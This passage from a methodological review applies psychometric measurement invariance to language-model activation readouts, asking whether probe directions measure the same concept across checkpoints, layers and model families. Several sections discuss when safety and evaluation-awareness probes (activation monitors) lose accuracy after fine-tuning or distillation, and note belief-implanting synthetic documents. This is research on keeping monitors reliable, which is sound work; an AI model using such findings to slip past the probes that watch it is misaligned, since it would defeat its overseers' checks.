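Equating the intercepts raised $\chi^2$ by 146.0 for four degrees of freedom, where anything above 9.5 is significant at the 5% level, so scalar invariance fails that test badly. But it holds by the conventional cutoffs, because the CFI fell by only .0042 and the other two measures stayed within Chen's limits. Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data known not to be invariant and found that a stricter CFI cutoff of .002 performed well (*Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement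 invariance*). Scalar invariance fails by that cutoff too. The girls' latent means were 0.18 and 0.23 below the boys' on the two scales, and whether to trust those figures depends on which criterion is chosen. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, which uses Chen's limits, acknowledges that there is no consensus on the best measures or cutoffs.

Another reason not to carry the .01 rule over to activations is that, under the CFI formula, the cutoff depends on how strongly the indicators correlate. The reported values imply that the formula's denominator, the baseline model's misfit, was about 34,000. Had the questions correlated more weakly and the denominator been 10,000, the same deterioration would have lowered the CFI by .014, and the intercepts would have failed. Cheung and Rensvold, and later Chen, chose cutoffs that suit the factor models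 psychologists fit to questionnaires. With activations, the researcher largely determines the correlations through the readouts she builds, and nobody has run the corresponding simulations.

### What researchers have found with language models' answers

Researchers have applied these ideas to what language models write, mostly by giving the models questionnaires. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality inventory 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a human sample, this item had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. In GPT-4 the loading was .25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item related almost as strongly to neuroticism. The analysis excluded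 another 18 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Sühr and colleagues estimated these loadings with principal components, which is less formal than testing nested models, but the gap is so large that a formal test is hardly necessary.

They extend the argument to comparisons between models. The benchmark MMLU contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on legal texts could raise its average score without making it more intelligent in general. In the factor model, the fine-tuning would have raised the intercepts of the law questions. Out of the same concern, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer categories, before anyone compares human scores with model scores. For comparisons between models or between versions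 of one model, he writes only that researchers may need to establish invariance first. The equation for means implies that comparing versions requires invariance just as much.

Simulated respondents have passed some levels of invariance testing and failed others. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had a language model answer as men and as women. Equating the loadings across the two groups lowered the CFI from .954 to .953, but equating the intercepts lowered it to .932, a drop about twice the conventional limit. A raw score difference between the simulated men and women on that scale could therefore arise partly because they answered individual questions differently at the same level of the trait.

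Models can keep the same ranking even when their scores change. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on cultural values while varying the topic, the role the model played, the language and the sampling temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, yet the models kept roughly the same order. We would expect this if changing the topic or role shifts every model's intercept by a similar amount. This stability helps with ranking many models under the same conditions, but not with measuring how far one model moved during training.

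### Prompts as persons, readouts as questions

We can apply the factor model to activations by treating checkpoints as groups and prompts as persons. The indicators are several separately built readouts of one concept, such as directions for sadness derived from stories, from dialogues and from diary entries. Each readout gives one number per prompt, just as each question gives one number per person. No published study appears to have run this kind of invariance test on activations at two checkpoints.

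The worked case has one readout, with the latent value set to 0 for neutral prompts and 1 for charged prompts at both checkpoints. The intercept is then the average reading on neutral prompts, and the loading is how much higher the average reading is on charged prompts. On the raw projections, the intercept rises from 4 to 9 and the loading from 2 to 4, so even metric invariance fails. Dividing by each checkpoint's mean norm makes the loadings equal at 0.04 and the errors, measured as the spread within each class, also equal at 0.04, but the intercepts still differ, at 0.08 and 0.09.

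That description depends on the researcher's choice to give the prompts the same latent values at both checkpoints. If they instead hold the intercept at 0.08, the latent values have to rise.

| At checkpoint B | If the baseline moved | If the emotion rose |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Loading | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Latent value, neutral prompts | 0 | 0.25 |
| Latent value, charged prompts | 1 | 1.25 |
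| Predicted reading, neutral prompts | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Predicted reading, charged prompts | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Both columns fit the data exactly, so a single indicator is not enough to tell whether the concept or the baseline moved. It is not enough to determine the loading either, because a loading of 0.02, with charged prompts two latent units above neutral ones, also predicts 0.09 and 0.13.

The researcher also has to decide what the latent value refers to. If it is the amount of emotion in the *text*, it is the same at both checkpoints by definition, and a model that represents emotion more strongly after training will have a higher loading. If it is the amount of emotion represented in the *model* while it processes the text, stronger representation means a higher latent value, and the loading should stay the same. Studies that compare emotion readings between checkpoints are usually about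 the model's state, but their prompts are labeled by the emotion in the text.

More readouts would help with the intercept, because the scalar step could then test whether a single change in the latent value explains the changes in all the readings. Suppose three readouts have loadings of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02 at both checkpoints. If the latent value rose by 0.25 on every prompt and the intercepts stayed the same, the readings should rise in proportion to the loadings, by 0.010, 0.015 and 0.005. If they instead rose by 0.010, 0.001 and 0.012, no single change in the latent value could explain all three, and at least two intercepts must have changed.

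The closest published work, Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), uses a different branch of psychometrics, generalizability theory, which divides the variance in a set of scores among the choices that produced them. Noël studied probe directions for detecting whether a prompt looks like a test. For each model, he paired each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting ordinary use, producing 36 directions built around the same task text. He scored each direction by how well it separated test questions from real user requests.

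In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the wording. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much of the rest was interaction, meaning that different wordings ranked the models differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, Noël put the reliability of a comparison between models at 0.018 with one wording. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

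Adding a constant to all of a model's readings leaves the score unchanged, so the interaction cannot come from intercepts. It suggests that loadings or error variances differ between models, or that the readouts don't measure the same thing. The directions give some support to that last possibility. Two directions built with the same wording from different items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. Readouts that differ this much might not pass the configural step. The coefficients come from only four models, and the magnitudes were different in two other families. Single-wording reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across all three families, far below the conventional 0.80.

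Noël's experiment also illustrates why passing an invariance test doesn't establish what the readouts measure. A classifier that saw only which words a prompt contained could separate the two classes almost perfectly, because the test questions were multiple-choice and the user requests were not. Several readouts built from such prompts could share a single factor, with equal loadings and intercepts at every checkpoint, even if that factor were only whether a prompt was multiple-choice.

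### Anchors and partial invariance

Three readouts give three measured changes between checkpoints, but there are four unknowns: the change in the latent value and a possible change in each readout's intercept. The researcher has to fix one of them by assumption. She can do this by choosing an anchor, which is an indicator whose intercept and loading she assumes are the same in every group. If the anchor is the readout with a loading of 0.04 and its readings rose by 0.010, the latent value rose by 0.25, and she can then calculate how far the other two intercepts moved.

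A comparison can therefore go ahead when only some indicators are invariant, a condition psychologists call partial invariance. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China and showed that items which work differently in two groups need not prevent a comparison. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* relies on a common rule that two items with equal intercepts are enough, and cites a simulation in which estimates remained unbiased with up to 80% of the items non-invariant.

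That only works if the researcher knows which items to trust. If four readouts each have a loading of 0.04, and three rise by 0.010 while the fourth does not change, two explanations fit the data equally well. The emotion may have risen by 0.25 while the fourth readout's intercept fell, or the emotion may not have changed and a new offset raised three readouts that happen to be similar.

The alignment method (Asparouhov and Muthén, 2014) automates this choice. Cheung (2025) lists it among the common ways to find non-invariant items. It starts from the configural model and picks the latent means and variances that make the remaining differences in loadings and intercepts as small as possible. The penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so a few large differences tend to add up to a smaller penalty than many small ones. In the example, a latent rise of 0.25 leaves one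 difference of 0.010, with a penalty of $\sqrt{0.010} = 0.1$. No latent rise leaves three such differences, with a penalty of 0.3. The method therefore selects the solution in which the emotion rose. This amounts to a majority vote among the readouts, which gives the wrong result if most of them share the same fault, a likely problem with four directions built from similar stories.

Prompts can serve as anchors too. A researcher who assumes that neutral prompts have a latent value of 0 at both checkpoints has anchored the scale on them, and in the worked case she would conclude that the baseline moved. Anthropic made a similar assumption in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview when it subtracted each model's emotion readings on plain factual questions. It also used a third set of prompts to check the comparison with distressed users, which amounts to trying a second anchor. The weakness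 is that post-training might also change the emotion represented on factual questions. For example, training an assistant to be cheerful could raise its cheerfulness readings on those questions too.

Educational testing checks more directly for what it calls differential item functioning. Examiners match people from two groups on their total score and check whether those with equal totals do equally well on one question. To apply this to checkpoints, a researcher would find prompts at A and B with the same average on all the other readouts and compare them on the readout in question. A gap that stays constant at every level of that average suggests that the intercept has changed, while one that widens or reverses as the average rises suggests that the loading has changed. However, if most of the other readouts have shifted, the matching itself is wrong.

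Meredith's explanation for such differences is that an item usually measures several things at once, and groups may differ in the ones the tester has ignored. For example, suppose a truth direction also reflects how famous a city is. If post-training changed how the model represents fame, that direction would shift relative to other readouts of truth, even though the model's representation of truth had not changed.

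### Comparing loadings with a cosine

Researchers who want a quick comparison of structure often use Tucker's congruence coefficient. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, defines it as

$$\varphi(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert}$$

where $a$ and $b$ list the loadings of the same indicators in two groups. This is the cosine between the two lists. By convention, values from .85 to .94 count as fair similarity and values of .95 or more as equality. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) uses the coefficient because a model can shift its average trait scores correctly and still fail to reproduce the relations between questions.

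The coefficient $\varphi$ is a cosine, so a change of unit doesn't affect it. The raw loading in the worked case doubled, and if the loadings of several other readouts had doubled as well, $\varphi$ would still be exactly 1. It contains no information about intercepts. It can also be high when one readout has changed a lot. If all four readouts have a loading of 0.04 at checkpoint A, and one has fallen to 0.01 at B, that readout has lost three quarters of its sensitivity but $\varphi$ is still .93. Loadings on a well-chosen set of readouts are nearly all positive, which raises $\varphi$ in the same way that a shared offset raises the cosine between activations. For two long lists of loadings drawn at random between 0 and 1, $\varphi$ is about .75. The thresholds for $\varphi$ therefore don't apply to the cosine between two concept directions, which have thousands of coordinates with mixed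 signs, because the chance level of that cosine is near 0 if the variance is well spread.

### Is invariance necessary at all?

Some social scientists think the requirement is exaggerated. The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues argued in 2021 that invariance tests penalize the constructs that best distinguish countries. On a scale with fixed ends, people in a country whose average is near the top have little room to differ from one another. Their answers to different questions then correlate weakly, the loadings fall, and the measure fails the test, even if the questions mean the same thing there as elsewhere. Welzel and his colleagues would rather judge a measure by whether country averages relate to other national differences as theory predicts.

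Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) also deny that invariance is a prerequisite, but because a question that works differently in one group may still be a legitimate part of the concept. Freeing its intercept or giving it less weight implicitly changes what is being compared. They would keep the full set of questions and treat disagreement among them as an additional source of uncertainty.

Meuleman and colleagues defended invariance testing in a reply to Welzel. They argued that correlations with outside variables cannot replace it, because using those correlations already assumes that the scores are comparable. If unequal intercepts distort the country averages, they also distort every correlation computed from those averages.

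Welzel's point about fixed ends also applies to some activation metrics. A probe score cannot exceed 1 and a cosine compresses strong readings, so the loadings of both can shrink when a concept becomes very strong. Projections have no ceiling, so they suit an invariance test better. His remedy is harder to apply, because two checkpoints provide only two averages to correlate with anything else. Within one checkpoint, a researcher could check whether prompts with higher sadness readings lead to sadder replies. But adding 0.01 to every reading would leave that correlation unchanged, so it cannot locate the zero point.

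The proposal from Robitzsch and Lüdtke looks more practical. A researcher could declare a set of readouts in advance, then report the average shift across them and how much the shift varies between them. That would summarize the readouts, but to claim that training raised the emotion itself, she would still need an assumption about the intercepts, because the equation for means has two unknowns on one side. Invariance is one such assumption, and an anchor is a weaker one. It is more useful to ask how large a violation must be to matter than whether it is statistically significant. *Evaluation of Five Effect Size Measures of Measurement Non-Invariance for Continuous Outcomes* (Gunn, 2019) compares ways of expressing that size.

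### Where the analogy with activations breaks

The factor model assumes that the errors of different indicators are unrelated, as when a person misreads one question but not the next. This assumption does not hold for readouts taken from the same residual stream vector. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.37, as Noël's did on average, and the remaining variation is equal in all directions, their errors also correlate at 0.37. A researcher who fits a standard one-factor model would mistake this correlation for evidence of a shared concept. They can correct for it by using the full vectors to calculate the error correlations from the variation within each class of prompts.

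These errors come from features of the prompts other than the one being measured, such as their subject, length and style. The same prompt gives the same reading every time, apart from small numerical differences, so repeating the measurement does not reduce the errors. Meredith distinguishes random measurement error from stable influences specific to one indicator, and nearly all the error in activation measurements is of the stable kind.

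Sample size is also largely arbitrary here, because researchers can generate as many prompts as they like, whereas psychologists are limited to the respondents they can recruit. Because $\chi^2$ grows with sample size, the same two checkpoints could pass an invariance test with 200 prompts and fail it with 20,000. Prompts made from one template are nearly identical, so treating them as independent further overstates the effective sample size. Both checkpoints normally process the same prompts, so the right model is one for repeated measurements of the same people, with prompts in place of people. *Executive Function and Language Expression in Preschool Children* uses this kind of model to test invariance over time. The model can also allow each prompt's errors at checkpoints A and B to correlate.

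The population that the results describe is also unclear. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes treat a model as one individual and sometimes as a whole population, often without justifying the choice. If checkpoints are treated as groups and prompts as persons, a successful test supports conclusions about the two checkpoints compared, on the kind of prompt used. Conclusions about post-training in general would require testing many pairs of checkpoints.

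The most serious difference concerns the intercept, and adding readouts doesn't remove it. Let $g$ be the vector by which an activation changes when the concept rises by one unit, and let $\delta$ be the change in the shared offset between the checkpoints. A readout with direction $v$ has the loading $g \cdot v$, and its intercept moves by $\delta \cdot v$. Now suppose the offset moved along the concept itself, so that $\delta = 0.25\,g$. Every readout then shifts by

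$$\delta \cdot v = 0.25\,(g \cdot v)$$

which is a quarter of its loading. This is precisely the pattern that a rise of 0.25 in the latent value would produce, and a hundred linear readouts would show the same thing. Scalar invariance can reveal an offset that points away from $g$, but not one that points along it.

There may be no difference between an offset and an emotion here, because a later block that reads the stream along $g$ receives the same input in either case. But training has usually changed that block's weights as well, and it may have learned to discount a constant amount. To find out, researchers need to look at what the model does with the signal. This is easier with a model than with a person because, as Sühr and colleagues note, researchers can intervene on a model directly. They could add the same known multiple of $g$ at an early layer of both checkpoints and see whether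 readouts at a later layer, and the model's answers, move equally far in each.

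## Does a direction found in one checkpoint measure the same thing in the next?

Adding the same multiple of $g$ to two checkpoints is a fair test only if $g$ represents the concept in both. Comparisons of emotion or persona readings between checkpoints usually rest on the same assumption. Some studies that check it find almost no loss of accuracy after heavy retraining, but one finds near-total failure after 1,500 steps.

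### Keep the direction, rebuild it or realign the activations

A researcher who has built a probe or concept direction at checkpoint A has three ways to take readings at checkpoint B. She can keep the direction, along with any means and standard deviations that belong to it, and apply it to B's activations unchanged. She can rebuild it at B from the same stimuli. Or she can realign B's activations with A's and then apply the old direction. To do this, she runs the same texts through both checkpoints and finds the matrix $T$ and the vector $t$ that bring

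$$\tilde{h} = T h_B + t$$

as close as possible to $h_A$. This is called an affine map. Fitting it requires pairs of activations but no labels.

The three designs respond differently to the same change in the model.

| What training did | Old direction kept | Direction rebuilt | Activations realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated the concept's direction | Gap between classes shrinks | Gap stays the same | Gap stays the same |
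| Shifted every input along the direction | All readings shift | All readings shift | No change |
| Strengthened the concept | Gap grows | Gap grows | No change |
| Lost the distinction | Gap disappears | Gap disappears on new prompts | Gap disappears |

Measuring a later checkpoint along a direction found in an earlier one makes a rotation look like a weakening of the concept. If the concept's direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the gap between the classes along the old direction shrinks to $\cos\theta$ times its former size, which is 87% for 30 degrees.

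Rebuilding the direction at each checkpoint corrects for rotation, but the new direction may represent something else. Laubrock built a truth probe at each checkpoint from simple statements about which country a city is in, then applied it to negated statements. He measured how well it separated true from false statements using $d'$, the gap between the two classes in units of the spread within them, which is negative if the probe ranks false statements above true ones. In OLMo 2 7B, $d'$ was −1.28 for the base model and +0.69 after supervised fine-tuning. In Apertus 1.5 8B, it went from −1.43 to +3.05. The base models' direction apparently tracked whether the city and country belonged together and was unaffected by the word "not". The simple statements could not have revealed this, because they are true exactly when the city and country belong together.

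Realignment helps keep a classifier working, but it is bad for measuring a concept's intensity because it can remove the change the researcher wants to measure. In the worked case, suppose each prompt's reading at B is twice its reading at A, plus 1. A map from B to A then halves the readings and subtracts 0.5, which turns 13 and 9 back into 6 and 4. The researcher would find no change, even if training had strengthened the emotion.

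It is also useful for finding out whether information has survived. Applying an old probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ to realigned activations gives

$$w \cdot (T h_B + t) + b = (T^\top w) \cdot h_B + (w \cdot t + b)$$

The right-hand side is itself a linear probe on B's activations. So if realignment makes a failed probe work again, the information was still linearly available at B.

### Rotation without much loss of accuracy

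Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to tell safe requests from unsafe ones in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1. His 450 prompts came from XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a computer process and killing a person. He always tested a probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

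The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models. The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the instruction-tuned ones. On prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The difference-of-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the instruction-tuned ones. To see whether this was unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation turned these by similar amounts, and turned the direction for prompt length further than the safety direction in every family. A large angle is therefore weak evidence that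 training affected one concept in particular, and this includes the 44-degree angle between the evaluation-awareness directions of the base and post-trained Olmo models.

The rotation angle did not predict the loss of accuracy. If rotation had been the only change, the old probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the class separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Probe weights usually differ from the difference of means, so some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory, and it did not hold consistently in the instruction-tuned models.

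A stable AUC can also hide an improvement in separability. Tsatsos trained a probe on the Qwen2.5-14B base model, where its AUC was 0.899. The same probe reached 0.926 on the instruction-tuned version, but a new probe trained on that version reached 0.951, so the old probe showed only about half of the gain.

Before computing these angles, Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Without this step, the cosine between the base and distilled directions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts he left out of training. With it, the average was 0.82 and the variation was small. A few very large coordinates dominate the raw cosine. Suppose each direction consists of one such coordinate and a remainder of length 1, and the remainders have a cosine of 0.82. If the large coordinate is 5 in both directions, the overall cosine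 is 0.99. If it is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the cosine is 0.65. With only a few hundred prompts, the difference of means in that coordinate depends heavily on which prompts are included. (One of the eight splits also used a much later layer than the others, which may explain part of the range.)

### Why other probes lost more

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports that light fine-tuning damaged probes far more often than quantization did. Duan trained probes at six layers each of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them after routine updates. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weight matrices, did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the add-on was trained on a quantized model. After fine-tuning, about one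 probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70.

Very light training can leave an old probe almost unaffected. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. With heavier training, the amount is a poor guide to how well the probe will work, since distillation on 800,000 samples is a much heavier intervention than a LoRA add-on.

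Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what the probes detect. In Duan's experiments, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe trained on XSTest. The median change for the XSTest probe was −0.005, so the two studies largely agree where they used the same prompts. However, Duan's XSTest probe started with an AUC of 0.99, and at that level a small loss of separation barely changes the AUC.

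Duan suggests that personal information may be fragile because it lies in directions with little variance, and because some of his fine-tuning data dealt with such information. The second explanation can't be the main one, because in a follow-up experiment the probe lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including some aimed at safety instead of privacy.

Token position probably matters as well. Laubrock trained probes on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to tell whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, then tested them on the post-trained versions, and also did the reverse. When activations were averaged over the tokens of the text, switching versions lowered the probes' $d'$ by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged across models. The largest single loss was 0.54, in the top layers of OLMo 2. Many of these probes were at the maximum measurable accuracy,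 which can hide a loss, but on short chat messages, where accuracy was below that maximum, the largest loss was still only 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 $d'$ in the upper third of the network.

Laubrock also swapped activations between checkpoints to find out where post-training had changed the answers. On textbook summaries, the Apertus base model's own answers had a $d'$ of 0.43, which supervised fine-tuning reduced to −0.04. Inserting the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned model at layer 16 did not restore performance ($d'$ = −0.11), but inserting the base model's activations for the question and answer cue after the text did (0.41). At that depth, post-training had mainly changed how the model read out the information rather than how it represented the text. In lower layers,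 the text activations carried part of the change.

This fits the other two studies. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the bare request, with no question or chat formatting after it. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the reply begins. In a smaller check, Duan found a larger loss for activations from the response (0.082) than for those from the prompt (0.030). Nobody has yet varied the position while holding the model, training and probe constant across all these settings, so position is still only a likely explanation.

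### The same probe after different kinds of training

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, compare two ways of training models on the same text. The text was a set of synthetic documents that describe an invented AI system as if it were real, used to give the models new beliefs and behaviours. They either fine-tuned the post-trained model directly or used a method they call grafting, in which they trained an add-on for the base model and then added it to the post-trained one. They fitted truth probes to the original post-trained models on 1,600 true and false statements, then applied the probes unchanged to the resulting models. The table gives the AUC on factual statements, averaged over layers and four sets of documents.

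| | Qwen3-14B, plain text | Qwen3-14B, chat format | Llama-3.3-70B, plain text | Llama-3.3-70B, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Trained directly | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Grafted | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Trained directly, then fine-tuned on chats | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Training the post-trained model directly on the documents lowered the old probe's AUC more than training the base model on the same documents first. In Qwen, most of the loss from direct training appeared only in chat format, which is further evidence that position and format matter. Further fine-tuning on chat transcripts partly restored the AUC.

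Nutter and colleagues also started every document with a short tag that the model saw but did not learn to produce. With the tag, direct training on the same documents left Qwen's AUC in chat format at 0.97. The model may have learned to confine the documents' content to contexts that contain the tag. The training method can also matter. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that penalizing changes to the leading directions of the weight matrices kept activations closer to those of the original model.

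Model size does not explain the results in any simple way. With the same documents, Llama-3.3-70B lost less than Qwen3-14B in chat format but slightly more on plain text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, showed no loss, but only for one set of documents and only on plain text. The losses also follow no consistent pattern by layer. At the last token, Laubrock found the largest losses in the upper layers. For add-ons trained on quantized models, Duan found the largest losses in the middle layers. Tsatsos found rotation at every layer, but the average loss never exceeded 0.03 at any layer.

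### Has the information moved or disappeared?

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the most complete failure of probes to transfer between checkpoints. In all three training runs, probes fitted partway through training fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further steps. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, without labels, restored their performance. The model therefore still encoded the information, but in a form the old probes could not detect.

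The experiment appears to use the small models, with eight layers and 256 coordinates, that Dingeto trained from scratch for the paper on stories generated from templates. In a model that small and specialized, 1,500 steps may be a large share of training, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a probe would fail in a large pretrained model. But it does show that "rotation" can be too simple a description. A map restricted to pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching or shearing the space along 16 to 64 dimensions. Dingeto tested this on three pairs of models, only one of which came from a single training run.

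Duan found the same kind of recovery in larger models, where refitted probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. He then tried realignment on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. He counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its loss or reached an AUC of 0.70. This criterion is lenient, but recovery was often almost complete. For personal information, for example, AUCs were 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations failed, so the flexibility of the map does not explain the recovery.

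Realignment gets harder as models get wider. A full affine map between two 4,096-dimensional streams has about 16.8 million parameters. A map fitted to fewer than 4,097 pairs of activations can usually reproduce those pairs exactly and still do badly on new text. The map should therefore be tested on texts not used to fit it, as Duan did.

Sometimes the information itself becomes inaccessible. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept chosen words easy to decode from its activations, then continued training without that objective. Before the objective was removed, newly fitted probes could identify which of 64 words had occurred eight positions earlier with 99% accuracy. The accuracy of newly fitted probes fell to 32% after 250 steps without the objective and 17% after 2,000, close to the 14% for a model that never had it. Words the objective had not covered stayed as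 easy to decode as before. An old probe would also have failed here, so its failure alone would not show whether the information had become inaccessible or the direction had drifted.

Post-training can make information harder to read even with a new probe, and reduce an old probe's performance further. At the last prompt token of Gemma 3 4B, the probes that Laubrock refitted after post-training scored 0.90 $d'$ lower on textbook summaries than those for the base model, and the old probes scored lower still. When an old probe fails, researchers should therefore fit a new one before concluding anything about the concept. If the new probe also fails, the information is no longer linearly readable, although the model may still encode it nonlinearly.

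### Why the scores can change when the accuracy does not

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to every score, or doubling them all, leaves it unchanged. A probe can therefore transfer perfectly by this measure even if its scores no longer have the same unit or zero point.

In the worked case, emotional and neutral prompts average 6 and 4 at checkpoint A, and 13 and 9 at checkpoint B. The two classes are one standard deviation apart at both checkpoints, so if the readings are normally distributed, the AUC is 0.76 at both. But if prompts above A's midpoint of 5 are classified as emotional, that threshold misclassifies 31% of the neutral prompts at A and 84% at B.

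Tsatsos observed a smaller change of this kind. At their default threshold, his probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts as unsafe in the base models. The same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% in the distilled models, although the AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042 in any family. The increase could mean that the distilled models represent harmless requests as more dangerous, or only that the probe scores shifted, and the AUC does not distinguish between these explanations.

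Accuracy at a fixed threshold is a stricter test, but it doesn't show that the unit stayed the same either. If every reading in the worked case had been twice as far from the threshold of 5, the class averages would be 7 and 3 and the standard deviation 4. The gap between the classes would have doubled, but accuracy would be identical because every prompt would stay on the same side of the threshold. Laubrock's transfer test cannot detect such changes because he standardized each checkpoint with its own statistics. This was reasonable because his question concerned only the direction.

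Nutter and colleagues used their old probes to estimate how strongly a model treats real and made-up entities as real, and recognized that the probes might have lost their calibration. Half of their test statements affirm that the entity exists and half deny it. They reversed the scores for the denials, so a shift that raises the truth score of every statement largely cancels out. This doesn't correct for a change in the scale of the scores. After direct training, Qwen3-14B's average score fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. A change of scale that shrank every score's distance from 50% to about two fifths of its original size would produce almost the same averages.

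The calibration check was the probe's AUC on unrelated factual statements, which cannot detect shrinkage because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, shrinkage cannot explain why the probe's AUC for telling real entities from fictional and made-up ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The model's answers also changed, with the probability it gave to made-up entities being real rising from 6% to 60%. Training therefore changed how the model treats these entities, though the drop in the average probe scores may overstate or understate the size of that change.

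## How can layers and model families be compared when their coordinates differ?

A direction found in one checkpoint often works in the next, but a direction from Llama has no meaning in Gemma because separately trained models don't share coordinates. Layers within one model are an intermediate case because they all write to the same residual stream but don't all use it the same way.

### Which layer corresponds to which?

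In 2023 Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, a tool for reading a model's provisional prediction at each layer. A researcher could apply the unembedding directly to an early layer, but the unembedding fits the stream as it is after the last layer. The tuned lens therefore passes the stream through an affine map first:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

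Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, and the researcher fits a separate $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer to bring its prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. No map would be necessary if every layer used the space exactly as the last one does, so a direction found at layer 10 may represent something else at layer 30, even before any correction for the growth of the residual norm. The map may also perform some of the later layers' computation, so it may not be purely a change of coordinates.

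Comparing two models requires a rule for pairing their layers. The simplest rule pairs layers at similar relative depths. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the other texts with the most similar activations. Layers at similar relative depths in two models shared more neighbours than other pairs of layers did, and the pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

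For one sample text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with an average of 0.05 expected by chance. Layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. The matching layers are at different relative depths, 31% of the way through Llama and 48% of the way through Gemma. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of layers as stretched and squeezed to fit each architecture, so equal percentages are only a starting point for matching layers.

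Another rule is to compare models at the layer where a probe or other measure works best in each. This favours deep models, which offer more layers to choose from. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared the best layer of each deep speech model with simple acoustic features that have only one layer. Selecting the best layer accounted for 46% of the deep models' reported advantage. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring on another removes the part of this advantage that comes from noise.

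Layers can also be matched by the point where the model settles on an answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) located this point in 14 language models at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. The models' similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Two layers at 60% depth could therefore be poorly matched if only one of the models has reached this point.

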